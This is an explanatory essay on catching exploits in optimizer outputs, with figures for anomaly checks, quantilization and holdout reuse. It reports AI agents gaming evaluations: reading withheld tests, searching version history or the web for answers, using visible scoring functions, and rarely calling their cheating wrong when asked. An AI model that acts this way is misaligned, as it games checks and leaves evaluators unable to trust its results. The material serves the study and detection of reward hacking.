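A few random tests will usually miss a rare flaw. If a flaw appears in one condition in 1,000, testing ten random conditions has only a 1 percent chance of revealing it. Testers also cannot try every combination of conditions, as Thompson acknowledged when planning to evolve circuits on several chips. Ten factors with three settings each give 59,049 combinations. Testers also vary only the factors they have thought of, and might never have included a soldering iron on the next bench.

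Varying the conditions also doesn't change the objective or the instruments. The West Virginia team could have driven through a hundred cities without learning about the particles if they had no particle sensor.

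## Flagging solutions that look unexpected

Physical tests cost too much to run on every design an optimizer produces, so people need a less expensive way to choose which ones to examine. One option is to look for oddities, such as an impossibly high score or a design unlike any earlier one. People can calculate these signs without understanding the solution, but each sign can also appear when nothing is wrong.

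| Sign | How an exploit could cause it | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Score beyond a proven limit | It evades the measurement | The limit's assumptions don't hold |
| Sudden jump in score | The search has just found a loophole | A breakthrough |
| Unusually short or cheap solution | It skips the task | A simpler method |
| Distance from the data behind the scoring model | The model's errors are larger there | A good design that nobody has tried |
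| Disagreement within a group of models | Only some of the models overrate it | Too little data on designs of that type |
| Extreme sensitivity to small changes | It depends on rounding or a cut-off | A finely tuned design, such as a lens |

A score beyond a proven limit comes first because it always means something is wrong. The order of the other signs depends on the problem.

### Scores beyond a proven limit

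AlphaEvolve's impossible score on the triangle problem was a sign of this kind, and so is a roof that collects more sunlight than would otherwise reach the ground in its shadow. Lin, Modi and colleagues (2026), in *SOL-ExecBench*, calculate similar limits for 235 problems in writing GPU kernels. A chip can perform only so many arithmetic operations and move only so many bytes per second, so a kernel's running time should be at least

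T = max(operations ÷ peak operations per second, bytes ÷ peak bytes per second).

For example, one problem requires moving about 126 megabytes, which takes 0.016 milliseconds at the chip's 8 terabytes per second. The arithmetic takes longer, 0.06 milliseconds, so that is the limit. If a kernel appears to run faster than its limit, Lin and colleagues review both the kernel and the limit.

The limit needs reviewing because the program calculates it from the size of the inputs, not their values. If most of the inputs are zeros, a sound kernel might skip much of the arithmetic and beat the limit. An impossible score therefore proves there is a mistake, but the mistake may be in the specification, the measurement or the limit's assumptions.

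A score within the possible range is only weak evidence that a solution is sound. Lin and colleagues found that a kernel can be ten times faster than the reference program and still take more than ten times the shortest possible runtime. An exploit could make such a kernel appear another nine times faster without crossing that limit. The researchers therefore also used other checks, such as counting the running threads and having a language model read the code, and flagged 14.5 percent of the AI agents' submissions as reward hacking.

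### Calculating the weaker signs

Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2025), in *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems*, use a standard statistical rule for suspicious scores. Let Q₁ be the score that a quarter of earlier solutions fall below, and Q₃ the score that three quarters fall below. The rule flags any score above

Q₃ + 3(Q₃ − Q₁).

If Q₁ is 10 and Q₃ is 14, the threshold is 26. The rule suits exploits that appear suddenly, but Shihab and colleagues found that only 24 percent of exploits did, while 67 percent developed gradually. If the tester keeps updating Q₁ and Q₃, a gradual exploit also raises the threshold.

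A very high score is more suspicious when scoring errors can be very large. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) simulated picking the highest-scoring of up to 65,536 candidates, where each score was a true value plus a random error. When the errors were normally distributed, picking from more candidates kept raising the winner's true value. When the errors followed a Lévy distribution, which occasionally produces enormous values, the winner's true value was never much above the average.

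Sensitivity is easy to test by changing the solution slightly and scoring it again. In the exploit from the two imaginary roofs in the test of units, the panels were too close together for the simulator to register the shadow. Raising the upper panel by a millimetre brings the shadow back and reduces the result from 2 kilowatts to 1, while the same change to the sound design doesn't affect its result. This test would miss the floating tiers from the solar-cell search, though, because they collect about as much light a millimetre higher.

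For a score that comes from a machine-learning model, the tester can train an ensemble, which is several models that do the same job but learn from different data or random seeds. Suppose five models predict the probability that each of two molecules is active:

| Molecule | Predictions | Average | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.78, 0.78, 0.80, 0.81, 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.02 |
| Optimized | 0.45, 0.71, 0.97, 0.98, 0.99 | 0.82 | 0.24 |

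The optimized molecule has the higher average, but the models' predictions for it vary far more. Subtracting one standard deviation from each average reverses the ranking, giving 0.78 for the ordinary molecule and 0.58 for the optimized one. Like second simulators, the models can share an error and make the same wrong prediction.

A tester can also measure directly how far a design is from the training data. A design may have ordinary properties in an unusual combination, so the calculation has to allow for correlation. If two properties lie x and y standard deviations from their averages and have a correlation of ρ, the squared distance is

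(x² − 2ρxy + y²) / (1 − ρ²).

Suppose heavier molecules are usually larger, with a correlation of 0.9. A molecule one standard deviation above average in both weight and size has a squared distance of about 1. An equally heavy molecule that is one standard deviation below average in size has a squared distance of 20, although neither property is unusual on its own.

### Treating the written objective as evidence

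An ensemble can also consist of different objectives. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) treats the objective that someone wrote as evidence about the one they intended. In the paper's example, an engineer, Alice, wants a robot to reach a target quickly and keep off the grass. She tests it on maps of grass and dirt, and never considers lava. An objective with a penalty for lava would have produced the same behaviour on those maps, so her choice of objective gives no evidence about whether the robot may cross lava.

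The method assumes that designers tend to choose objectives that work well on the maps they have in mind. Let w* be the intended objective and w the written one. The probability that a designer writes w is proportional to

exp(β × V),

where V is the expected value, according to w*, of the behaviour that w produces on the original maps. A larger β means a more skilful designer. Bayes' rule then gives a probability for each possible intended objective. The robot samples several of them and chooses the route whose worst result is best.

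Suppose each step subtracts 0.1 points from the score. A short route takes six steps, one of them across lava, and a detour takes ten. Lava has a value of 0 in the written objective and values of −5, 0 and 5 in three sampled objectives.

| Route | Lava worth −5 | Lava worth 0 | Lava worth 5 | Worst result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | −5.6 | −0.6 | 4.4 | −5.6 |
| Detour | −1.0 | −1.0 | −1.0 | −1.0 |

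A robot that literally follows the written objective takes the short route. The cautious robot takes the detour, although nobody told it that lava was bad.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested this on simulated maps that were 5 percent lava. The cautious robot reliably avoided lava when its sensors identified each type of terrain. In harder trials, it had no lava detector and received only 50 numbers describing each square. It still avoided lava when the objective used those numbers directly, but did worse when the objective relied on a classifier that labelled every square as grass, dirt or target.

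The same reasoning could apply to the solar-cell search. An objective that required every panel to have support would have ranked ordinary roofs in the same order as the original objective, so a cautious search would have avoided floating tiers. But the search would need a measurement related to support, and at least one of the objectives it considered would have to use that measurement. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that the method can't be expected to work well unless the possible objectives include a good approximation to the true one.

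They also acknowledge that a robot this cautious avoids unfamiliar things that would be good, "like a giant pot of gold". They suggest using the uncertainty to ask the designer questions instead. For example, the solar team could have answered a question about whether panels needed support without understanding any particular roof.

### Comparing a solution with a trusted one

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, trained neural networks to control simulated systems with deliberately flawed objectives. In one task, the network drove a car that had to merge onto a highway. The intended goal was a short average journey time for all the cars, but the written objective rewarded high average speed. Small networks merged, slowing the other cars slightly. Larger ones stopped on the ramp and never merged, which kept the highway traffic fast but left their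 own car stuck. The behaviour changed abruptly as the networks grew, so results from smaller networks gave little warning.

Pan and colleagues then made a benchmark for detecting such failures without knowing the true objective. A detector receives one trusted controller, which performs acceptably, and has to decide whether another controller is problematic. Their own detectors measured how much the two controllers' choices of action differed in the same situations. The benchmark had 74 controllers, 38 of them problematic, across five tasks.

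The results varied greatly between tasks. A detector can be judged by how often it gives a problematic controller a higher anomaly score than an acceptable one, where guessing would achieve 50 percent. A detector based on the average difference in actions reached 89 percent on a traffic bottleneck, but only 55 percent when speed replaced journey time. Another detector, based on the range of differences, reached 71 percent on that task but only 57 percent on a different merging task. All three detectors in the main results fell below 60 percent on at least one task. The samples were also small. One task had seven problematic and three acceptable controllers, so a result of 81 percent means the detector ordered 17 of 21 pairs correctly.

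Later detectors have scored better on other tests. Shihab and colleagues combined six detectors and tested the combination on 2,156 training episodes that experts had labelled. It flagged 81.7 percent of the reward hacking, and 78.4 percent of its flags were correct. But two of the six detectors compare the written objective with the true one, which a user with a misposed problem usually can't measure.

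Wang, Joshi and colleagues (2025), in *Is It Thinking or Cheating?*, look for solutions that took too little effort. Counting the words in an AI model's reasoning doesn't work, because a model can copy an answer and surround it with plausible steps. Their method, called TRACE, instead measures how early the model could have answered:

1. Cut the model's written reasoning short at several points.
2. At each point, make it answer immediately and record how often the answer earns the reward.
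3. Calculate the area under the curve of these success rates.
4. Flag the model if the area is larger than its average before training.

For instance, an honest model might succeed 10 percent of the time after a quarter of its reasoning, 20 percent after half, 50 percent after three quarters and 100 percent at the end. The average, a rough estimate of the area, is 45 percent. A model that has found the answer in the question might succeed 90, 95, 100 and 100 percent of the time at the same four points, for an average of 96 percent.

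In one experiment, Wang and colleagues disguised the correct answers to maths problems as ID numbers, and a small model learned to use them without mentioning it. They measured detection with the F1 score, which combines the detection rate with the share of flags that are right, up to a maximum of 1. TRACE scored almost 1, compared with about 0.7 for a much larger model that read the reasoning. On coding problems, TRACE scored 0.6 and the model that read the reasoning scored less than 0.1. The threshold in step 4 works only if the model wasn't already cheating before training. In another coding experiment, the smallest model stopped writing reasoning, which left nothing to measure.

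*Self-Commitment Latency* (2026) compares a model's early answers with its final answer, so the tester doesn't need to know the reward. On 50 school-level maths problems, it clearly separated honest reasoning from reasoning with a hidden hint. An honest model may also settle on its answer early if the problem is easy, so an early answer is more suspicious on a hard problem.

Other recent methods look for unusual patterns inside neural networks. *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026) points out that sound and exploitative answers can both score highly, and trains a detector on the scoring model's internal activity. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes an index that flags answers whose internal representations lie far from the rest.

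These studies show progress on language models, but mostly on loopholes that the researchers had planted. The methods need written reasoning or a scoring system with internal activity to inspect, so they don't directly apply to a roof that an evolutionary search designed and a conventional simulator scored.

### Why most flags can be wrong

Even a good detector produces mostly false alarms when exploits are rare. Suppose 20 of 1,000 solutions are exploits, and a check has a 90 percent detection rate and a 5 percent false-alarm rate. It flags 18 of the 20 exploits and 49 of the 980 sound solutions. Only 18 of its 67 flags are right, or 27 percent. In general, if p is the share of exploits, d the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate, the share of flags that are right is

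pd / (pd + (1 − p)f).

The check is still useful. Only two of the 933 solutions without a flag are exploits, so the risk among them is 0.2 percent instead of 2 percent.

In Shihab and colleagues' labelled data, 21.3 percent of episodes involved reward hacking, and 78 percent of the flags were right. Their figures imply a false-alarm rate of about 6 percent. By the same calculation, if only 2 percent of episodes had involved reward hacking, about 21 percent of the flags would have been right.

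Requiring two checks to flag a solution can help. If two checks each had the rates in the example and made independent errors, they would both flag about 16 exploits and two or three sound solutions, so 87 percent of the solutions flagged twice would be exploits. But unusual designs often trigger several checks at once, so the real improvement would probably be smaller.

### Discoveries also look unexpected

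The false alarms may include the solutions people most want. Suppose ten of the 980 sound solutions are discoveries, and the check flags eight of them along with 41 ordinary ones. Its false-alarm rate is still 5 percent overall, but 80 percent for discoveries.

Any sign that measures novelty can also flag valid solutions. A detector that compared Krenn's optical design or NASA's evolved antenna with earlier designs would probably have flagged it. Loosening the threshold doesn't solve this, because it also lets more exploits through.

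No discovery can exceed a proven limit while the limit's assumptions hold. In engineering, a check for sensitivity to small changes is also less likely to flag a useful discovery, because a design that sensitive would be hard to build anyway. An example is a roof that works only if its panels are accurate to half a millimetre.

### What to do with a flagged solution

A user who can't understand a flagged solution can reject it, pay for a more expensive test, or settle for a more ordinary solution. Rejecting all 67 flagged solutions would remove 18 exploits, but also 8 of the 10 discoveries. Rejecting them all makes sense if a failure would be disastrous and an ordinary solution is nearly as good.

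Testing is better when a discovery would be valuable and the test itself is safe. Testing each of the 67 flagged solutions with a second simulator or a prototype would take about four tests per exploit found, compared with 50 if the user tested all 1,000. It would still miss the two exploits that weren't flagged.

Choosing an ordinary solution avoids the need to judge a strange one. Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at MIRI, formalized this idea as quantilization for a 2016 workshop. A q-quantilizer takes a source of ordinary solutions, such as the designs that human engineers might produce, ranks them by score, and picks one at random from the top fraction q. A 0.1-quantilizer, for example, picks from the top 10 percent.

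Suppose the source produced the 1,000 solutions in the example. The top 100 can include at most the 20 exploits, so a 0.1-quantilizer has at most a 20 percent chance of picking one. A user who always takes the highest-scoring solution will get an exploit if one ranks first. A 0.01-quantilizer gives no guarantee, because the top ten could all be exploits.

More generally, if the source produces solution a with probability D(a), the quantilizer picks it with probability at most D(a)/q. Let c(a) be any harm that the score leaves out, measured so that it is never negative. Then

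expected c under the quantilizer ≤ (1/q) × expected c under the source.

MIRI's *New paper* (2015) gives the examples of a 0.1-quantilizer, whose expected cost is at most 10 times the source's, and a 0.01-quantilizer, whose expected cost is at most 100 times the source's. Taylor also proved that no other strategy with the same limit on cost can achieve a higher expected score.

The bound is useful only if the source rarely produces harmful solutions. *When to use quantilization* argues that people may leave a requirement out of an objective, but are unlikely to forget to penalize mistakes they often make themselves. This is plausible for roofs, since human designers forget to write down that panels need support but almost never draw floating panels. It is less plausible if the source is an AI model that often writes exploits.

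*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks with human demonstrations. In one, a one-legged figure was supposed to hop forward, but the written objective rewarded leaning forward. A program that maximized the objective made the figure lean until it fell over. Quantilizers did better than maximizers on all three tasks, as judged by the intended goal. A 0.01-quantilizer also did much better than simply imitating people on the hopping task, but quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation on the other two.

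Choosing q is difficult too. *Embedded Agency* (2019) warns that users can keep adjusting q to improve apparent performance, increasing the risk each time, until the system fails, possibly without warning. A quantilizer would seldom pick something like the bent antenna, because human engineers would seldom propose it. Quantilizers therefore suit problems where a good conventional answer is enough.

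### Exploits with modest scores

Checks for surprising scores miss exploits whose scores look ordinary. Lin and colleagues found AI agents that did 32-bit calculations with 16-bit numbers and converted the results back. This saves time, but not an impossible amount. If a sound kernel takes ten times as long as the hardware limit, an exploit that doubles its speed still takes five times as long as the limit, which looks like ordinary good work. The researchers addressed this exploit by requiring more accurate answers.

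An exploit can lack the other signs too. The fusion controller steadied the plasma, as everyone had hoped, but it also strained the reactor. An exploit may also resemble earlier solutions, take as much effort as a legitimate one, and keep working after small changes.

Removing the highest scores can leave a modest exploit as the highest-scoring program. On the cloud-scheduling task, a program that found the scoring function and used it to choose an answer worth 0.012 would have stayed below the researchers' cut-off of 0.015 and still beaten the legitimate programs. To catch it, someone would have to check how the program got its answer, for example by recording whether it called the scoring function.

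## What changes when the optimizer is stronger or sees the checks

On the cloud-scheduling task, the researchers applied their cut-off of 0.015 to programs that the search had already produced. The search had no information about the cut-off, so it didn't favour cheats that stayed just below it. If the researchers had built the cut-off into the score and run the search again, a cheat worth 0.0149 could have ranked first. How much a check is worth therefore depends on what reaches the optimizer:

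- The optimizer may never receive the result, because people run the check once on the finished solution.
- People may patch the specification or rerun the search after each failure, so later solutions depend on earlier results.
- The optimizer may be able to represent the check and aim at passing it. The check might be part of the score, or the optimizer might be an AI model that has learned how people usually test such solutions.

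### Results that never reach the optimizer

If the optimizer never receives a check's result, an exploit can still pass, but the search doesn't favour exploits that do. Every kind of blind check, from vacuity checks to anomaly flags, is then as useful as usual and has the same blind spots.

*SpecBench* (2026) gives coding agents 30 tasks, each with visible and held-out tests, and uses the gap between the two pass rates to measure exploitation. The longest task is to write an operating-system kernel, for which the reference solution has about 110,000 lines. Few people could review that much code, but they can compare the pass rates without reading it.

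A stronger search can still make a passed check less reassuring, because it changes the mix of candidates the check has to filter. Suppose 1 candidate in a million is sound and 1 in 10,000 is an exploit, and a check catches 99 percent of exploits without ever rejecting a sound solution. On average, a million candidates then include one sound solution and 100 exploits. The sound solution and one exploit pass, so half of what passes is flawed. The table shows what happens when exploits become ten times as common, or when people add another check.

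| Exploits per million candidates | Checks | Exploits that pass | Flawed share of what passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | One 99% check | 1 | 50% |
| 1,000 | One 99% check | 10 | 91% |
| 100 | Two independent 99% checks | 0.01 | 1% |
| 1,000 | Two independent 99% checks | 0.1 | 9% |
| 100 | Two, but the second misses half of what the first missed | 0.5 | 33% |
| 1,000 | Two, but the second misses half of what the first missed | 5 | 83% |

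When the ratio of exploits to sound solutions grows tenfold, the share of exploits that pass every check has to shrink tenfold to keep the flawed share of accepted solutions the same. Adding an independent check can easily achieve this, but adding one that shares the first check's errors may only halve the share of exploits that pass.

A stronger search may find more sound solutions as well as more exploits. If half of the solutions that pass are flawed, and sound solutions and exploits both become ten times as common, half will still be flawed. Stronger search raises the flawed share only if exploits increase by a larger factor than sound solutions do. That is most likely when solving the problem as intended is very hard or impossible, as with the programming problems in *EvilGenie* whose tests contradicted the problems' own rules.

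### Patching and rerunning

Rerunning a search until something passes increases the chance that an exploit gets through, even if the search learns nothing from its failures. If each run produces a different exploit and the check catches 99 percent of them, the chance that at least one of 100 runs gets through is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63 percent. Recording the number of attempts is important because someone who sees only the final solution can't tell how many others failed.

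Most teams also patch the specification between runs. The solar team's connectivity rule stopped the floating panels, but the next search found slivers that let light through. In *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents*, Luo, Luu and colleagues (2026) followed three repairs to tasks for AI agents in more detail. On one coding task, an agent could look up the official fix in the project's version history. An early repair removed the fix from the history, and the recorded exploit no longer worked. But a copy of the withheld test remained elsewhere in the task's files, and an agent read it in one of seven new attempts. After the researchers removed the copy, no agent reached the protected material in the next set of attempts, and one solved the task honestly.

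On another task, agents had to reconstruct a description of an industrial robot from the shapes of its parts. Three models instead found the description online, each in a different place. Blocking those three addresses would have left others available, so the repair cut off network access. Each model then made three new attempts, and the only success came from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. That success was the only evidence that any of these models could still solve the task after the repair.

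These cases suggest four steps after a patch:

1. Confirm that the old exploit now fails.
2. Confirm that a known sound solution still passes.
3. Run a new search, since the old exploit tests only the flaw that prompted the patch.
4. Check the new winners as strictly as the old ones.

### How a held-out check wears out

The fourth step gradually makes the check less reliable. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) demonstrate this in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* with a simulated analyst who has 20,000 records. Each record contains 10,000 random measurements and a label chosen by coin toss, so no method can predict the labels of new records with more than 50 percent accuracy. The analyst splits the records into an open half and a held-out half, keeps the measurements that correlate with the label in the same direction in both, and combines 500 of them into a prediction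 rule. The rule appears to be more than 63 percent accurate on the held-out half, but only because the analyst had already used that half to choose the measurements, so it was no longer an independent test.

A counting argument bounds the damage from such reuse. Suppose people draw a held-out set of tests at random, and any exploit chosen in advance has a one in a million chance of passing. After k pass-or-fail results there are at most 2ᵏ possible histories, and each leads to one next solution. The chance that the next solution is an exploit that passes is therefore at most 2ᵏ in a million. This limit is about 0.1 percent after 10 results, but it exceeds 100 percent after 20 and so no longer provides any guarantee.

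The limit is much lower if failures are rare. Twenty results with at most one failure can form only 21 histories, which keeps the chance below 0.003 percent. A team can therefore reuse a held-out check many times to confirm solutions it already has good reason to trust, but the check soon becomes unreliable if the team uses it for debugging, where most solutions fail.

Dwork and colleagues turn this into a practical method called Thresholdout, which stands between the analyst and the held-out data:

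1. For each question, it calculates the average on the open data and on the held-out data.
2. If the two are close, it returns the open-data average, which the analyst could have calculated anyway. It varies the threshold for "close" slightly at random.
3. If they aren't close, it returns the held-out average with some random noise added, and deducts one from a budget.
4. When the budget runs out, it stops answering.

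In the coin-toss experiment, this kept the reported accuracy within about 4 percentage points of the truth. The general guarantee is that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every answer to m questions is within τ of the true value for as long as the budget B lasts. The number of held-out records must be at least a constant times

(ln(m/δ) / τ²) × min{B, √(B ln(ln(m/δ)/τ))}.

The number of questions appears only inside logarithms, so with δ at 5 percent, going from 1,000 questions to a million increases the first factor by about 70 percent. The budget matters more, because allowing 100 times as many detected failures requires roughly ten times as many records.

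The guarantee covers only gaps that arise by chance when tests are sampled at random. If every possible test has the same gap, as in *EvilGenie*, drawing new tests doesn't help. The guarantee also doesn't apply to a fixed routine like the solar team's connectivity check, since there is no sample to replace.

### When the optimizer can aim at the check

Volkswagen's engineers knew the exact sequence of speeds in the laboratory test, so passing it was almost no evidence of how much the cars emitted on the road. AI agents also seem to exploit scoring more when they can see it. In 2025, METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, found that OpenAI's o3 exploited the scoring in 30.4 percent of attempts on one set of tasks and 0.7 percent on another (cited by Luo, Luu and colleagues). METR suggested that this might be partly because o3 could see the scoring function in the first set, though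 the tasks also differed in other ways.

A check remains reliable against a stronger optimizer, or one that sees the check, if passing it establishes something regardless of how the solution was produced. The Lean kernel accepts only valid proofs, whatever information a prover has about the kernel. A sanity check on the specification alone runs before any solution exists, so no solution can influence it.

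| Check | After patching and rerunning | When the optimizer can aim at it |
|---|---|---|
| Sanity checks and mutation tests before the search | Full value if repeated after every patch | Full value |
| Proofs and proven limits | Full value | Full value while their assumptions hold |
| Random inputs drawn after the solution is final | Good with a new draw each time | Good against exploits that fail often |
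| Physical tests | Good if the conditions vary | Good if the solution can't recognize or anticipate the conditions |
| Fixed held-out tests and second simulators | Declines with each use | Poor |
| Vacuity checks on a solution | Declines | Poor, since one suitable run is enough |
| Anomaly flags | Declines | Poor, since exploits can look ordinary |

"Full value" means only that the check is as good as it was before, with the same blind spots.

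Random inputs are useful because an optimizer that knows how people will choose them still can't predict which ones they will choose. Like physical trials, though, random inputs usually miss rare failures, and an optimizer that can optimize against the check will tend to find exploits whose failures are rare.

### Early evidence on stronger optimizers

Pan and colleagues tested nine flawed objectives in 2022, in simulations of traffic, an epidemic, diabetes treatment and an Atari game. As they enlarged the neural networks, the result people wanted got worse for five of the nine, abruptly in four. Training for longer and allowing more precise actions could have the same effect. But a flawed objective wasn't always harmful. In the Atari game, one objective rewarded a plane for surviving while shooting as little as possible, although the true goal was a high score. Larger networks flew better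 and survived longer, which also earned them more points.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the effect more precisely for language models. A large scoring model stood in for human judgment, and smaller models learned to imitate its preferences. The researchers then generated n answers to each prompt, picked the one that a small scorer liked best, and looked up its "true" score in the large one. They found that the true score followed

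R = d(α − βd),

where α and β depend on the small scorer. The distance d measures how far the selection has moved the answers from what the language model would normally write. It is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which for this method is ln n − (n − 1)/n.

The true score peaks at d = α/(2β) and then declines. With α = 1 and β = 0.2, for example, it peaks when the small scorer picks from about 1,400 answers. When it picks from more, the chosen answer is worse on average, even though the scorer rates it higher.

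Enlarging the language model didn't make this worse. Models with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same distance from their starting points, and the small scorer overrated their answers by almost the same amount. This seems to conflict with Pan and colleagues' results, but Gao and colleagues compared models that had moved equally far. The two studies are compatible if the harm comes mainly from how strongly the search optimizes, and larger networks sometimes optimize more strongly.

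Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, add the amount of evidence that people supply. Suppose a scorer learns from M comparisons between pairs of answers, and the optimizer may move a KL divergence of at most K. In their model, true quality can rise above the average by no more than

σ√(2 min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)}),

where σ is the spread of true quality among answers and p is the chance that an answer suits a given prompt. The comparisons enter because M of them involve at most 2M answers, and nobody has any evidence about the rest. If p is 1, a thousand comparisons allow a gain of at most 3.9σ and a million allow 5.4σ, so a thousand times as much evidence raises the ceiling by only 38 percent. When picking the best of n answers, the number of comparisons has to grow at least in proportion to n, or the extra search is wasted.

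The model treats each answer's quality as independent, but real scorers can generalize from one answer to similar ones. Its predicted square-root-of-logarithm pattern still closely fit experiments with up to 300,000 comparisons.

### Ability and tendency

Recent measurements of AI agents are harder to interpret because two things change at once: whether a model can find an exploit, and whether it uses one. Luo, Luu and colleagues examined 3,810 passing attempts for confirmed cheating. On a set of coding tasks called SWEBench Pro, the share of passed tasks with confirmed cheating changed as follows:

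| Company | Earlier model | Peak | Latest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 24% (Claude Opus 4.7) | 73% (Claude Fable 5) | 11% (Claude Fable 5.1) |
| OpenAI | 2% (GPT-5.1) | 68% (GPT-5.6 Sol) | 0% (GPT-6 Astra) |

Up to the peak, newer models were finding exploits that older ones had not used. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on 70 tasks that GPT-5.1 had passed without cheating, and the reverse happened only once. The newest models cheated less. They may have become less inclined to use these exploits, and are unlikely to be less able to find them. The researchers don't attribute the drop to better alignment, because they didn't equalize the models' access to version history and the internet. The newest models also passed fewer tasks, but this explains little of the drop. On the 36 tasks that Fable 5.1 passed, Fable 5 had cheated on 24 and Fable 5.1 on four.

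Other results also suggest that training matters more than general ability. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) found no exploits by Claude Opus 4.5, which completed 88.5 percent of the benchmark's tasks, and exploits in 13.9 percent of cases for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) compares R1-Zero with its sibling DeepSeek-V3, which had a rate of 0.6 percent. R1-Zero received extra reinforcement learning, which may explain the difference, although the survey warns against inferring a general effect of scale from such comparisons. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026), which plants loopholes in 21 text-based games, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 rarely exploited them and often won honestly. A model's tendency to use one kind of loophole didn't predict its tendency to use another.

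In *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found no clear trend in cheating with capability in its cybersecurity tests. Every model in the analysis tried to cheat at least some of the time. When asked afterwards, models described their cheating as wrong less than half the time, so asking the optimizer is a poor substitute for a check. AISI adds that even if more capable models don't cheat more often, their cheating may do more damage and be harder to detect.

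In December 2026 the security startup Gray Swan published a tracker that compares AI agents across 25 scenarios with opportunities to cheat. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports cheating rates from 0.8 percent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8 percent for Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 4.1 percent of runs and Grok 4.7 in 50.9 percent. Two of the strongest public models, GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, therefore cheated far less often than Gemini 3.8 Flash and Grok 4.7.

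Measured cheating rates depend heavily on the test. According to IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’*, Claude Opus 5.5 had a rate of 4.1 percent on Gray Swan's tracker but 11 percent on CheatBench, a benchmark from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety. Gray Swan warns, in a passage quoted in TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, that even the lowest rates can add up. At 0.8 percent, an agent that met 500 opportunities to cheat would be expected to do so about four times.

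A low tendency to cheat offers even less protection when a search keeps only the best-scoring solutions. If a language model writes an exploit in 0.8 percent of its programs and an evolutionary search samples 1,000 programs from it, the search will almost certainly get at least one exploit (a 99.97 percent chance, if the programs are independent). If exploits score higher than honest programs, the search will select one. Quantilization weakens this selection. An evolutionary algorithm without a language model has no tendency apart from keeping whatever scores well.

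### Is checking easier than solving?

Whether people can keep up with stronger optimizers depends partly on whether checking a solution is easier than finding one, which has long been disputed. Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, gives examples where it clearly is. A sudoku can take a long time to solve, but anyone can check the finished grid. A website like Instagram takes a team years to build, but people can quickly see whether it works. In the talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, the AI researcher Jan Leike applies the same idea to software. People are bad at finding every bug in a large program, but if an AI model points to a possible bug, they can judge much more easily whether it is real.

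One objection is that people chose these examples because they are easy to check. Sudoku belongs to NP, a class of problems defined by having solutions that a computer can check quickly. For other problems, checking a solution can be harder than producing one. Anyone can write a program that eventually stops, but no procedure can determine for every program whether it stops. Multiplying two large prime numbers is also easy, but confirming from the product alone that it has exactly two prime factors is much harder.

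A reviewer can, however, reject a program that doesn't obviously stop and ask for a simpler one or a proof. This makes the solver responsible for producing something that people can check, as Lean does in mathematics. But a reviewer who keeps sending solutions back until one looks right is patching and rerunning, which favours solutions that merely look right.

Leike's example also covers only confirming a specific bug, which is much easier than confirming that no bugs remain. People can keep fixing the bugs an AI model reports, but when the reports stop, the model may have reached the limit of its ability. Relying on this process may be good enough for software whose failures are cheap to repair, but not for a bridge or a reactor.

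The examples leave out the hardest part of misposed problems, which is checking a solution against T when T differs from S. Sudoku has complete rules, so S and T are the same. A visitor can quickly see that a website displays photographs, but not that it exposes its users' passwords. A computer can check almost any solution against S, but writing down T completely enough for a computer to check may take as much work as solving the problem.

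### Stronger auditors

The progress that helps optimizers find exploits also helps auditors find the flaws first. AI audits of theorem statements have caught mistranslations that expert reviewers missed. Luo, Luu and colleagues describe another group's system in which one AI model attacks a task's tests, another repairs them, and a third confirms that legitimate solutions still pass. Across 1,968 tasks from five benchmarks, the attacker could exploit 16 percent using only the task description. On KernelBench, a set of GPU programming tasks, repairs cut the success rate of the study's attacks from 62 percent to zero, though a stronger attacker might still succeed.

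As a simple model, suppose a specification has 20 flaws, and an audit finds and repairs a share a of them before the search. If the optimizer finds, on average, a share s of whatever flaws remain, it finds 20 × s × (1 − a) flaws.

| Share the audit repairs | Share the optimizer finds | Flaws the optimizer finds |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 1.8 |
| 50% | 50% | 5 |
| 90% | 90% | 1.8 |
| 99% | 99% | 0.2 |
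| 90% | 99% | 2.0 |

If the auditor and the optimizer improve together, exploitation first increases and then decreases. The model assumes they find flaws independently. If the flaws the audit misses are also hard for the optimizer to find, the outcome is better than the table shows.

The last row may be more realistic, because an auditor has to recognize that a high-scoring solution is unwanted, which is harder than just getting a high score. For example, an AI audit might have flagged the ambiguity in Ben Green's problem, but only Green could say what he meant.
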